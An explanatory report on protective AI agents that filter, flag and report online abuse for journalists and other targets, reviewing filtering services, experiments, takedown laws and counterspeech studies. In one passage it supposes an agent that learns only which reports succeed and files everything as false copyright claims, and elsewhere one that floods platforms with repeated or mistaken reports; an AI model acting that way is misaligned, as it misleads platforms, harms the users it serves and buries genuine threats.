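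A person whose agent quarantines abuse needs a way to recover harmless messages without opening all the abusive ones. PEN America recommends that filters use signals beyond the text, such as the age of the sender's account, shared connections and earlier messages between the two people. The agent could use the same signals to sort the quarantine. Suppose a journalist's agent quarantines 30 harmless messages and 360 abusive ones during a pile-on, and 20 of the harmless messages and 10 of the abusive ones come from people she has written to before. If she opens only messages from those people, she recovers two-thirds of the harmless messages and reads 10 abusive ones instead of 360. But she won't find messages from new sources this way, because they have no history with her.

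### Separate alerts for threats

The proposed dashboard would also mark death threats, threats of violence and doxxing. Alerts need their own threshold because, unlike in filtering, a false alarm does less harm than a miss. If missing a threat is 99 times as harmful to the journalist as a needless alarm, the agent should alert her whenever the chance of a real threat is above 1 per cent. A system that only scores messages for abuse can't do this, since it gives a threat and a crude insult the same label.

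Such a low threshold will produce many false alarms, and how much they matter again depends on the number of messages. If a detector wrongly marks 2 per cent of ordinary messages as threats, it would raise about 40 false alarms on the night when the journalist receives 2,000 replies. She or her editor could read those 40 in seven minutes, compared with five and a half hours for all the replies. Over the year of 100,000 messages, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms, or five or six a day, and she might well start ignoring them.

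Whether a detector finds a threat depends on how the sender words it. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told PEN America that a classifier for death threats is fairly feasible to build, but that the task gets harder as the abuse becomes less explicit. Even explicit wording can cause problems, as casual uses of "shoot" did in Wang and colleagues' 2024 study. A polite note that mentions the journalist's train would probably get past both the abuse filter and the threat detector and reach her inbox, where she might at least notice it.

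### Asking a friend to screen

A trusted person can spare the user most of the reading. Squadbox, the 2018 email tool, was built for this, and some of the people its developers interviewed already relied on friends. One forwarded messages unopened for a friend to read, and another had given a friend all her passwords. Squadbox let users decide which mail their friends saw and what happened to rejected messages. Friends could tag messages by type, which suited an interviewee who wanted to hear about death threats and doxxing immediately but never needed to see insults.

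A friend can handle cases that a simple filter couldn't. One interviewee's former partner harassed her by email, but she couldn't block him because they had a child together. She could have forwarded only his messages to a friend. Some of his messages mixed abuse with information she needed, and Mahar and colleagues were working on a way for the friend to black out the abusive parts.

Mahar and colleagues tested the tool with five pairs of friends. The friends' main difficulty was keeping it up over time. Engadget (2018) reported that they became slower to respond and less confident in their decisions, and one remarked on how much work it was. The people they were helping began to feel guilty about asking. Five pairs are too few to show how often friends misjudge messages. But a delay can do as much damage as a wrong decision, for example if the journalist receives a threat about tonight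 and the friend doesn't read it until tomorrow.

Squadbox was designed to limit the burden. Several friends could share the work, the tool notified them in turn, and they saw the abuse only when they visited its website. Users could also switch screening off between attacks. But if the journalist's agent hides 1,500 of her 2,000 replies during an attack, one friend spending ten seconds on each would need more than four hours, and four friends would need about an hour each.

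Delegation also exposes somebody else to the abuse. The interviewees thought abuse would upset their friends much less if it wasn't about the friends themselves or their identity. But if an activist's closest friends belong to the group under attack, the abuse may be about their identity too.

People in the Squadbox trial worried little about privacy, and less as time went on. But a journalist's sources haven't agreed to let her friends read their messages. An editor would be a safer screener than a friend, and PEN America recommends that users control how much each helper can see and do. The journalist could also keep known sources' messages private by exempting them from screening, as Squadbox allowed, but a new source's first message would still go to whoever was screening.

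## What have deployed tools achieved?

Squadbox relied on friends to screen messages, and the work wore them out. Sports organisations can pay people to do it, and their services have produced the largest published figures on filtering. Most of these figures count the messages a service scanned, hid or reported. They don't measure whether athletes read less abuse, felt better or stayed online. A few controlled experiments have measured effects on people, but the participants weren't selected for being under attack.

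None of these tools is a full AI agent. The sports services combine automated detection with human analysts, and Block Party followed fixed rules. The experiments used browser extensions that hid or reordered posts automatically.

### FIFA's Social Media Protection Service

FIFA, football's world governing body, launched its service in 2022 with the players' union FIFPRO. The service monitors abuse aimed at every participant in a tournament, without their having to ask. Software scans public posts and mentions, human analysts check what it flags, and FIFA reports confirmed abuse to the platform. The service also offers optional moderation, which hides abusive comments under a player's or team's posts as they arrive, so followers don't see them either. In 2022 moderation worked on Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, but not on Twitter, which had no way to hide a reply completely, or on TikTok,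 which didn't let outside software hide comments automatically.

FIFA (2026) reported that the service scanned more than 6 million posts and comments during the group stage of the 2026 World Cup and sent 225,000 to human reviewers, who found 89,000 of them (about 40 per cent) abusive. The table compares these figures with those for the 2022 World Cup, from FIFA's analysis of that tournament, and the 2025 Club World Cup, from Daily Guide's *FIFA Reports Over 30,000 Abusive Posts To Social Media Platforms In 2025* (2025). For 2025, the confirmed posts are those that FIFA reported to platforms.

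| Tournament | Scanned | Flagged for review | Confirmed | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 World Cup | 20 million | 433,696 | 19,636 | 4.5% |
| 2025 Club World Cup | 5.9 million | 179,517 | 20,587 | 11.5% |
| 2026 World Cup, group stage | 6 million | 225,000 | 89,000 | 39.6% |

The last column shows the software's precision before human correction. The software may well have improved, but precision also rises when more of the posts are abusive. Reviewers confirmed about 15 of every 1,000 scanned posts as abusive in 2026, compared with one of every 1,000 in 2022. FIFA's figures also don't cover abuse that the software failed to flag.

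The counts also don't measure how much abuse has grown. FIFA compares the 89,000 abusive posts with 6,700 at the same stage in 2022, a 13-fold increase, although the service scanned only a third more messages. The 2026 tournament had 48 teams instead of 32, and FIFA says better detection contributed to the increase. Better detection raises the count even if players receive no more abuse than before.

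By the final weekend the totals were much larger. FIFA (2026) announced on 18 July that the service had removed more than 7 million potentially harmful posts and comments from view and reported over 200,000. Its staff had reviewed more than half a million messages that the software detected and passed more than 1,000 threats to the authorities. The 7 million figure is hard to reconcile with FIFA's count at the end of the group stage, which was only about 181,000 hidden "hateful comments". The two announcements describe the hidden material differently, so the figures may cover different material.

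FIFA's totals for 2022 differ too. The July announcement reports 470,000 posts and comments removed at that tournament, whereas FIFA (2023) reported 286,895 comments hidden. Hiding increased about 15-fold between the two World Cups based on the newer figure, or about 24-fold based on the older one. According to the 2022 analysis, its total includes spam.

Even a consistent total of hidden comments would be a poor measure of success, because a filter that hid every comment would have the highest total. FIFA hasn't said how many of those comments were harmless. Its 2022 analysis includes a page by FIFPRO on how abuse affects players' mental health, but doesn't compare players who used the service with players who didn't. According to the analysis, Twitter removed only 23 per cent of the posts that FIFA reported, a result that doesn't depend on FIFA's own activity.

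### Threat Matrix in tennis

Professional tennis uses a similar service called Threat Matrix, run by Signify Group. The Women's Tennis Association (WTA) and the International Tennis Federation, now World Tennis, introduced it in January 2024. Software flags public posts on five platforms, and analysts assess them in 57 languages. Investigators then gather evidence on the most worrying accounts and work with tournament security teams. The service covers more than 10,000 players and officials.

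The ITF's *World Tennis and WTA report significant progress in online abuse fight* (2026) gives the results for the 2025 season. The service analysed 1.2 million posts and comments and classed over 12,000 as abusive, or about one in 100. It classed 3,726 as serious, a category that includes violent, sexual and racist abuse and targeted threats. Platforms removed 66 per cent of the serious posts.

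The number of posts removed is more informative than the number reported, because removed posts are no longer online. But about 1,270 serious posts stayed up, and a player may have read the others before they came down. Platforms might also have removed some posts without the service's help.

The two tennis bodies also say that 89 per cent of the accounts responsible for serious abuse in 2024 did not reappear in 2025. There is no comparison group to show how many would have stopped anyway, so the service's deterrent effect is unknown. Many might have stopped, since angry gamblers were behind 59 per cent of the serious abuse, and somebody who threatens a player after losing one bet may never do it again. If 85 per cent of the accounts would have stopped without the service, it made a difference of 4 percentage points, but if only half would have, the difference was 39 points. To estimate the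 effect, the tennis bodies would need to follow similar accounts that the service took no action against.

The figure is also based on accounts rather than people, so an abuser who abandons one account and opens another would count as not having reappeared. According to WTA (2026), the 35 accounts that the service referred to law enforcement were linked to 12 individuals.

Platforms removed 26 accounts that had each posted more than 30 abusive messages and together produced 21 per cent of all the abuse detected that year. Removing a few accounts could therefore spare players a lot of abuse, provided the owners don't come back under new names.

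### Do the tools work as advertised?

A more direct way to check a filter is to send it abuse, as Shukla and colleagues did with AutoMod. In 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested Instagram's safety tools for teenagers the same way. These tools belong to the platform but do some of the same jobs as a protective agent.

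Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports tests of 47 tools. The testers set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and abusers, then acted out a scenario for each tool. They rated 30 tools red because the tools no longer existed or could be got round in under three minutes. Another 9 were yellow because they worked with limitations, and 8 were green.

Tools that had to assess wording did badly in tests. The testers couldn't trigger Hidden Words, which is supposed to filter offensive message requests. The sender of a comment telling a teenager to kill herself got no warning. Another tool warned users about an insulting caption, but gave no warning once the testers changed "hate" to "h8" and replaced the insult with a Spanish one.

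Simpler controls mostly worked. Users could turn off comments, choose who could comment and delete several comments at once. But turning off comments or restricting who can comment would also shut out the journalist's new sources. One tool was meant to block a person's other accounts along with the first, but it failed.

Meta, which owns Instagram, called the findings erroneous and misleading, according to tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*. The ratings were strict. A tool could lose its green rating if users had to switch it on or if it reduced harm instead of preventing it, so even a good quarantine folder might have been rated only yellow. The tests also didn't measure how often teenagers meet abuse. Other platforms have similar problems. NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds* describes a 2026 audit of Instagram,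 Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, in which 51 of 86 features were broken, missing or buried in the settings.

### Tools that disappear

Block Party, Tracy Chou's filter for Twitter, worked but did not last. It let users set rules about who could reach them. In *Twitter Blocked Tracy Chou's Anti-Harassment App*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, Chou explained that users could filter out accounts with few followers, no profile photo or a recent creation date. A stricter setting let through only people the user followed and the people they followed in turn. Block Party muted everyone else and moved their mentions to a folder that the user or a trusted helper could check later.

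Twitter had given Block Party free access to its data under a contract that ran out on 31 May 2023. TIME reported that Twitter then wanted $42,000 a month for enough data to keep the app running, but Chou said on the podcast that this price wouldn't have covered the access the app needed. Block Party couldn't afford the price, and the service closed.

Neither account includes figures on whether Block Party's users read less abuse or felt better. The closest evidence is that Chou was less willing to post after the closure because she knew how a wave of abuse would affect her. This is weak evidence, since she is one person and founded the company, but it concerns whether somebody keeps speaking in public, which the sports services don't report.

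Many other filters depend on Perspective API, Jigsaw's free toxicity classifier, which will shut down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement.

At its peak, Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Hartmann and colleagues also found 241 research papers that had used or studied it. Perspective was fast, free and available in 18 languages, so a small organisation could build a filter such as TRFilter without training a model.

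Perspective also had serious faults. It gave a sentence the same score regardless of who was speaking, and it scored only the first 501 characters of a message, so a threat at the end of a long one didn't affect the result. Jigsaw also retrained the model, sometimes without telling users. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. A filter with a fixed threshold could therefore have started letting through much more abuse.

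Perspective has no direct replacement. Jigsaw mentions "various tools" inspired by it but doesn't name them. One option is Detoxify, a classifier from the company Unitary that uses a similar definition of toxicity. Developers can run it on their own computers, so nobody can switch it off remotely. Another is a language model given a written policy to apply. It usually costs more per message, and if it runs on a company's servers, the company can withdraw it too.

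Developers who switch from Perspective to another classifier can't simply keep their old thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from one classifier doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. A developer could run some of these texts through the new classifier and find the threshold that flags a similar share of them as the old one did. The new filter would then be about as strict as the old one, but it would make different mistakes.

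### What experiments have found

Researchers can test filters on live social media without the platform's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X with 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. *Science* published the study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025.

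When a participant opened the main feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence. If a post contained at least four of these, the extension moved it further down the feed. In a parallel experiment, the extension added more such posts to the feed. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed. The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed nothing for the first three.

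Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people about 5 points less angry and about 4 points less sad, out of 100, while they were reading, but surveys after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

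The experiment shows that outside software can apply a language model to a live feed with an initial delay of only about three seconds, and that this can change how people feel. It didn't test whether such software protects people from personal abuse, since a post attacking Democrats may anger a Democrat who reads it but isn't a threat addressed to that person.

A more recent trial, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), tested something closer to a protective agent. It used an extension to hide posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that scored above 0.33 for toxicity on Perspective. This reduced the toxic share of what people saw from about 8 per cent to almost nothing. The main analysis covered 664 people over six weeks.

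Filtering worsened participants' mental health, raising symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. The extension hid random posts for part of the control group, and this had no effect on symptoms, so the harm seems to come from hiding toxic posts in particular.

The researchers think the harm has a social cause. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations among people whose feeds the extension filtered. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from ordinary accounts in their social circle and fewer from public figures. A rude post may be part of an argument among friends, and someone who can't see it may feel left out.

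This result may not hold for the journalist. The researchers recruited ordinary social media users without looking for people who had been harassed, and the extension didn't filter direct messages. Much of what it hid was probably not about the participants. The extension also left no sign that it had hidden a post, and the recruitment material hadn't explained what it did. The journalist would know that her agent was filtering and could open the quarantine whenever she wanted.

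Still, the trial is a good reason to doubt that hiding a message always helps the user. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to view them, which is what most of the disabled participants in Heung and colleagues' study wanted. They also suggest filtering posts from peers more lightly, which could reduce loneliness but would be risky for someone whose abuser is a former partner or a colleague.

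A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative feeds on 9,386 people across Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. It found no effect on wellbeing. Taken together, the feeds slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, but people also reported somewhat more negative experiences. Only one of the five feeds deliberately moved toxic posts down, so the study doesn't contradict the finding that hiding such posts can do harm.

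In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Ordinary users spent less time on the platforms, and what they wrote became less toxic. Filtering might still increase participation among people whom abuse has driven away, as Chou's experience suggests, but the researchers didn't study them.

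### A trial with people under attack

None of these experiments selected participants for being targets of harassment, and the trials of Squadbox and Puffin were too small to measure a change in wellbeing. The sports organisations are well placed to run better studies. But comparing players who use FIFA's optional moderation with players who don't would be misleading, because the most heavily abused players may be the most likely to sign up. Users could then look worse off than non-users even if the service helped them.

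In a fairer test, researchers would immediately give the service to a random half of the players who want it, and to the rest six weeks later. They could compare how much abuse each group read, how many threats and friendly messages it missed, how anxious its members felt and how often they posted.

The trial would need to be fairly large. To have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple comparison needs roughly this many people in each group:

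n = 16 / d²

A trial would need about 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15, the size of the harm in the toxicity trial, and about 180 per group to detect an effect twice as large. Threat Matrix covers more than 10,000 players and officials, so even the larger trial might be possible. Making somebody wait six weeks for help with death threats would be hard to justify, so both groups would need threat alerts from the start, and the trial would test only the hiding of other abuse.

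## What happens when the agent files reports?

When the agent reports a message instead of hiding it, it asks a platform or the police to act against the sender, who could even be prosecuted. But hiding doesn't help with some kinds of abuse. If somebody publishes an intimate picture of the journalist, the harm comes from other people seeing it, so she needs the platform to remove it.

Much of the research on reporting tools therefore concerns intimate images. The tools with published results are simpler than full AI agents: a chatbot that drafts reports, a helpline whose staff file them, and a system that recognises copies of a picture.

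### A report, step by step

*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 13 people in the US about reporting intimate images that others had shared, or threatened to share, without their consent. All 13 had at least started a report, so the study offers little evidence about people who never tried.

The agent should save a record of the abusive message, including the link, before it does anything else. One woman repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to publish her nude photos, and then found that Reddit wouldn't let her report him. On Discord, she deleted messages she found hard to look at and lost the evidence she needed for a report. An agent that automatically blocks and deletes before saving a record would make the same mistakes faster.

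Next, the agent has to match the abuse to one of the platform's rules. An impersonator stole another interviewee's erotic photos, opened a fake Instagram account and used a website to solicit sex from the interviewee's followers. The interviewee had to choose between impersonation, harassment and inappropriate content on Instagram's form, so they searched online for the category most likely to work.

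The category an agent chooses for a report can decide whether the platform removes the content. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of those reported as non-consensual nudity for more than three weeks. Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, attributes the difference to legal pressure.

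An agent that learned only which reports succeed would start filing everything as a copyright claim. But copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it, so the claim would be true for a selfie but false for a picture taken by a former partner. A copyright notice can also reveal the sender's identity to the abuser.

Filing is the step that suits software best, because every site has its own form. One woman had just learned one site's process when her pictures appeared on another. The interviewees wanted people to help them decide whether and how to report, and software to find and fill in the forms. An agent could also spare them from looking at the pictures again. One interviewee had to find their stolen photos on an abusive website and take screenshots before Google would accept a request.

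The user should still read the description before the agent submits it. Moderators on Discord banned a teenager after she reported a man who had offered her money for sexual images. She then left details out of her report to Reddit because she feared another ban. An agent that automatically included every detail it had could get its user banned too.

After filing, the agent needs to check whether the platform has acted. The interviewees' most common complaint was that platforms replied late or not at all. One interviewee completed Google's form four to six times because websites kept putting the photos back, sometimes within a day. An agent could check the links every hour and file again when a photo returned.

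The agent can appeal a rejected report if the platform allows it. The appeal should add new information, such as earlier messages that show an apparently harmless post is part of a threat, because resending the same report gives a reviewer no reason to change the decision. Platforms responded much more readily to the few interviewees who had lawyers. An agent could draft a lawyer's letter, but it couldn't credibly threaten to sue.

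### Agents that look for images

Some of the same researchers are working on an agent for these tasks. *Protecting People Online*, from the Michigan Institute for Data and AI in Society, describes a 2025 pilot grant to build web-based AI agents that find, report and monitor images on behalf of victim-survivors. The team doesn't appear to have published any results yet, including how many images the agents find or how often they report the wrong ones.

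Before reporting a picture, the agent has to recognize its user in it and know whether she consented to its publication. Several of the interviewees chose to share sexual pictures of themselves, and an agent that reported every nude photo of them would get their own posts taken down. The agent should ask its user about each new picture. If she says she never agreed to have it published anywhere, the agent could report further copies without asking again.

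A web search will also miss copies shared through private channels, such as email and direct messages. In Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, these channels made up 19.6 per cent of the places where the British helpline's clients said people had shared their images.

In *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, Falduti and Radu (2026) built a chatbot that drafts a report but doesn't file it. It asks victims where they are, what happened, where and when it happened, and when they discovered it. It leaves blanks for personal details to protect victims' privacy, and they fill these in before sending the report to the platform and the police. Three legal and police experts thought the chatbot collected enough information to start a case, but no victims tested it.

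Any future agent can be measured against the helpline's staff, who reported 20,841 images for people who sought help in 2025. Platforms had removed more than 94 per cent of them by the time of the annual report, leaving up to 1,250 online. The helpline also counts 24,786 "reports" for the year, but 20,396 of these were sessions with a chatbot that guides people through advice pages. *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*, from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, uses the helpline's totals to report a fortyfold rise in cases between 2015 and 2024. Much of that rise must come from the chatbot, which opened in 2022.

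### Sharing a fingerprint instead of the image

StopNCII, a free service from the charity that runs the helpline, can act before anyone publishes a picture. The user selects the picture on their own device, and software there calculates a hash, a short code that identifies it. The picture stays on the device, and StopNCII passes only the hash to participating platforms, which compare it with the hashes of pictures on their services. These hashes change little when somebody resizes a picture, so near-copies still match, but heavy cropping or editing can prevent a match.

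The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that StopNCII.org was protecting 2 million images and had supported more than 785,000 cases, and that Bluesky had joined. The 2 million figure doesn't measure how many uploads platforms have blocked.

StopNCII and a searching agent would make up for each other's weaknesses. StopNCII covers only participating platforms, and the user must have a copy of the picture. The interviewee whose photos were stolen no longer had copies. An agent could report to any site that accepts removal requests, but only after the picture was posted. When it found a new picture, it could also help the user register the hash with StopNCII.

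A hash doesn't show whether a picture is intimate, so somebody could try to register an ordinary news photo to suppress it. At Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, analysts assess the picture first. They confirmed child sexual abuse imagery in 1,175 of the 1,894 reports the service received in 2025, or 62 per cent, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026). The other reports weren't necessarily false, since a picture can distress a child without meeting the legal definition. But checking requires a stranger to look at the picture, which StopNCII was designed to avoid.

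### The legal channels

In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives victims a right to fast removal. It covers real intimate images and realistic AI-generated ones, but not insults or written threats. The person in the picture can file a request, and so can "an authorized person acting on behalf of such individual". The written request must contain:

- a physical or electronic signature from either of them
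- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that it isn't consensual, with any relevant information
- contact details for either of them

The platform must remove the picture within 48 hours of receiving a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A cropped version isn't identical, so the agent may have to report it separately.

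The removal section doesn't define "authorized person". A lawyer with the victim's permission presumably qualifies, but software isn't a person, so the safest course is for the agent to prepare the request and the victim to sign it. Even when someone else signs, the good-faith belief that the picture is non-consensual has to be the victim's own, and an agent's 95 per cent confidence can't replace it.

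The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) covers all illegal content, so the journalist could use it to report a threat. Article 16 lets anyone send a notice. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and the sender's name and email address, and state that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. Notices about child sexual abuse offences don't require the sender's name and email address.

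| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Intimate images published without consent | Any illegal content |
| Who may file | The person shown or an authorised person | Anyone |
| Time limit for the platform | 48 hours | None fixed, but it must act in a "timely" way |
| Rights of the person reported | No reply procedure | Receives reasons and can usually appeal to the platform |
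| False reports | No penalty in the removal section | Platforms must suspend frequent offenders |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, began enforcing the American removal duty on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests. It had already sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. It doesn't appear to have sued anyone under the Act yet.

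The FTC's guidance would make an agent's work easier. It advises platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, give each request a tracking number and explain any refusal. The agent could store the number, check the link after 48 hours and prepare a complaint if the picture is still there. A platform that breaks the rules risks a penalty of $53,088 per violation.

### When harassers file the reports

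An abuser can use the same channels by posing as a victim. He could try to silence the journalist by signing a removal request in her name and claiming that a video from her investigation is an intimate image. US copyright law lets the person reported send a counter-notice and seek damages for a knowingly false claim, but the removal section of the TAKE IT DOWN Act provides for neither. Miers (2025) calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, but accepts that the abuse it targets is serious.

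The platform also has a financial reason to remove doubtful material. Suppose, using invented numbers, that wrongly removing a post costs it $50 and wrongly keeping one carries a 1 in 100 chance of the full penalty, an expected cost of about $531. Under the same cost rule that sets an agent's threshold, the platform should remove a post whenever the complaint has more than about a 9 per cent chance of being valid. A fake request therefore wouldn't need to be very convincing to succeed.

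The Act does give platforms some reason to check requests. It protects them from liability for a removal only if they act in good faith and the facts make unlawful publication apparent. But as the National Law Review points out, 48 hours isn't much time to verify a request and find the copies. There seems to be no published count of false requests since May.

A protective agent could help its user respond to false reports. It could tell the journalist as soon as her video disappears, and keep the original file and publication record so she can ask the platform to restore it. One interviewee wanted a process that was fairer to everyone, in which victims would sign a sworn statement and the people they reported could answer it.

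### Too many reports

An agent can also file many false reports by mistake. If FIFA's software had reported every post it flagged during the group stage of the 2026 World Cup, without human review, platforms would have received 136,000 mistaken reports. At 30 seconds each, their staff would have needed more than 1,100 hours to reject them, while reports of genuine threats waited in the same queue.

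Even accurate reports can overload reviewers if agents repeat them. The person impersonated on Instagram reported the fake account every day and asked friends to report it too. Instagram eventually disabled it for three days. If agents learned that repetition works, every user's agent would repeat its reports, and platforms could no longer use the number of reports to judge which cases were urgent. The repeated reports would also look much like those from a group of harassers targeting an innocent person. The agent should therefore combine related posts into one report and file again only when the abuse returns or it has new evidence.

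Platforms might respond to a flood of reports by giving less weight to those from software. There is no good published evidence of how often they do this, but European law requires something similar for people or organisations that frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices. Under Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must warn them and then suspend the processing of their notices for a reasonable period. It has to consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of the total, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the sender's intention.

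An honest mistake about a borderline insult shouldn't count as "manifestly unfounded", because the term refers to notices that even a layperson could see are baseless. But suppose a company files reports for 1,000 users through one account, and a faulty update makes its agent report friendly messages as threats. The platform could stop processing notices from that account, including those from users who are really being threatened. Giving each user a separate account would reduce this risk, as would having users approve reports before the agent files them.

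### Going to the police

Evidence for a police report has to identify the sender and show that nobody has altered the record. If the journalist receives a threat, her agent should save the original message and any attachments, the surrounding conversation, the link, the date, time and time zone, and the account's permanent ID as well as its display name, which the sender can change. It should do this before requesting removal. A hash of each saved file can later show that the file hasn't changed. The agent should keep its own summary separate, since a language model may leave out or misstate something important. If a sexual image may show a child, the agent should save the link but not the image, because possessing a copy can itself be a crime.

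Good records matter because the platform may be the only party that knows who owns an account. One woman's lawyer needed almost seven weeks and several lawsuits to find out from Instagram who had been sending messages about her.

The journalist should decide for herself whether to contact the police. Of 320 helpline clients who had already done so, 244 described the experience as negative because officers were unsympathetic, did nothing or blamed them. People satisfied with the police may have had less need to call a helpline, so the share among everyone who goes to the police is probably lower. Reporting can also put someone in danger. Among women who contacted the helpline and could identify the perpetrator, 53 per cent named a current or former partner. An agent can't tell from an abuser's messages whether a police visit would stop him or make him violent.

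For the same reason, the agent should keep police reports separate from removal requests. The sample report that Falduti and Radu published contains requests both to remove the pictures and to start legal proceedings against the person responsible. Someone who only wanted the pictures taken down could send it to the police and request a prosecution without meaning to.

Some victims pay a private company instead. In October, the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a "sextortion relief" service for people being blackmailed with threats to publish their intimate images. The FTC alleges that the operator misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A court has temporarily halted the operator's activities. An agent shouldn't promise to identify an anonymous abuser either.

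If a threat is immediate, the agent should alert the journalist at once and, if she doesn't respond, contact someone she has chosen in advance, such as her editor, who can call the police. In the EU, reporting a threat to the platform may lead to police involvement even if nobody calls them, because Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting company to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety. The agent should tell the journalist this before it reports a death threat, especially if she knows the person who sent it.

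## Should the agent answer the abuser?

The journalist might want her agent to answer abuse for several reasons, and whether a reply works depends on the reason. If she wants to change the sender's behaviour, the reply works when the sender deletes the post or sends less abuse afterwards. If she wants support in front of onlookers, it works when fewer people like or repost the abuse, even if the sender never changes. A reply can also set a boundary, such as "do not contact me again", and it works if the messages stop. Or it can waste the sender's time, which helps only if the sender would otherwise have spent that time abusing her or somebody else.

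Most experiments on replies to online abuse have measured effects on the abusers, and a few have looked at onlookers. In nearly all of them, the abuse targeted a group, such as migrants, and the replies came from someone other than the target. People wrote some of the replies and language models wrote others, but none came from an agent working for a victim.

### Replies written by people

In 2021, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues published an experiment on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Some received a reply that appealed to empathy, made a joke or warned of consequences, and a control group received no reply. Appeals to empathy increased deletions by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Jokes and warnings had no consistent effect. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter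 Hate Speech* describes the reduction as about a third fewer racist or xenophobic comments. A drop of a third can equal only 0.1 standard deviations if some users post far more hate than others.

Several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment in the winter of 2021–22. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 2,102 senders of xenophobic tweets. The researchers replied within 24 hours from six accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. Some replies asked the sender to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the targeted group, some asked the sender to remember being attacked online, some mentioned a friend who had been hurt by similar tweets, and some simply expressed disapproval.

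Among senders who received no reply, 5.1 per cent deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6 per cent after a disapproving reply and 8.7 per cent after one of the three appeals to perspective. Compared with not replying, it took about 28 appeals to produce one extra deletion. The replies had no statistically significant effect on how much xenophobia senders posted over the next four weeks.

The researchers also read the senders' 418 answers. Only 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the xenophobic message more forcefully or attacked the account that had replied. The researchers had sent replies to 1,470 people, the same as the number of abusive messages that the journalist's agent caught in her pile-on. If her agent answered all of them and got the same results, she would get about 45 deletions and about 180 more hostile messages. People who are already attacking her personally might well be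 more hostile than that.

### Replies written by a language model

A language model could tailor each reply to the post, which ought to make the reply more persuasive. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested this on 2,664 X users who had posted hate speech. They randomly assigned each user to no reply, a stock message or a reply that the model Llama 3 wrote about that user's post. Replies of both kinds either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. The researchers then tracked the users for two weeks.

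| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Stock warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Model-written appeal to empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Model-written warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The stock warning worked best, reducing hateful posts by about one per user. People who received the model's warning posted significantly more hate than those who received the stock warning. The model's appeal to empathy made people less likely to delete their posts than if they had received no reply, and their later posts became more toxic than those of people who received the stock appeal.

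The evidence that the model's replies backfired is fairly weak, though. The main analysis made 18 comparisons, so about one would be significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Four were significant, but none would remain so after a strict correction for the number of tests. A safer conclusion is that tailoring the replies didn't help.

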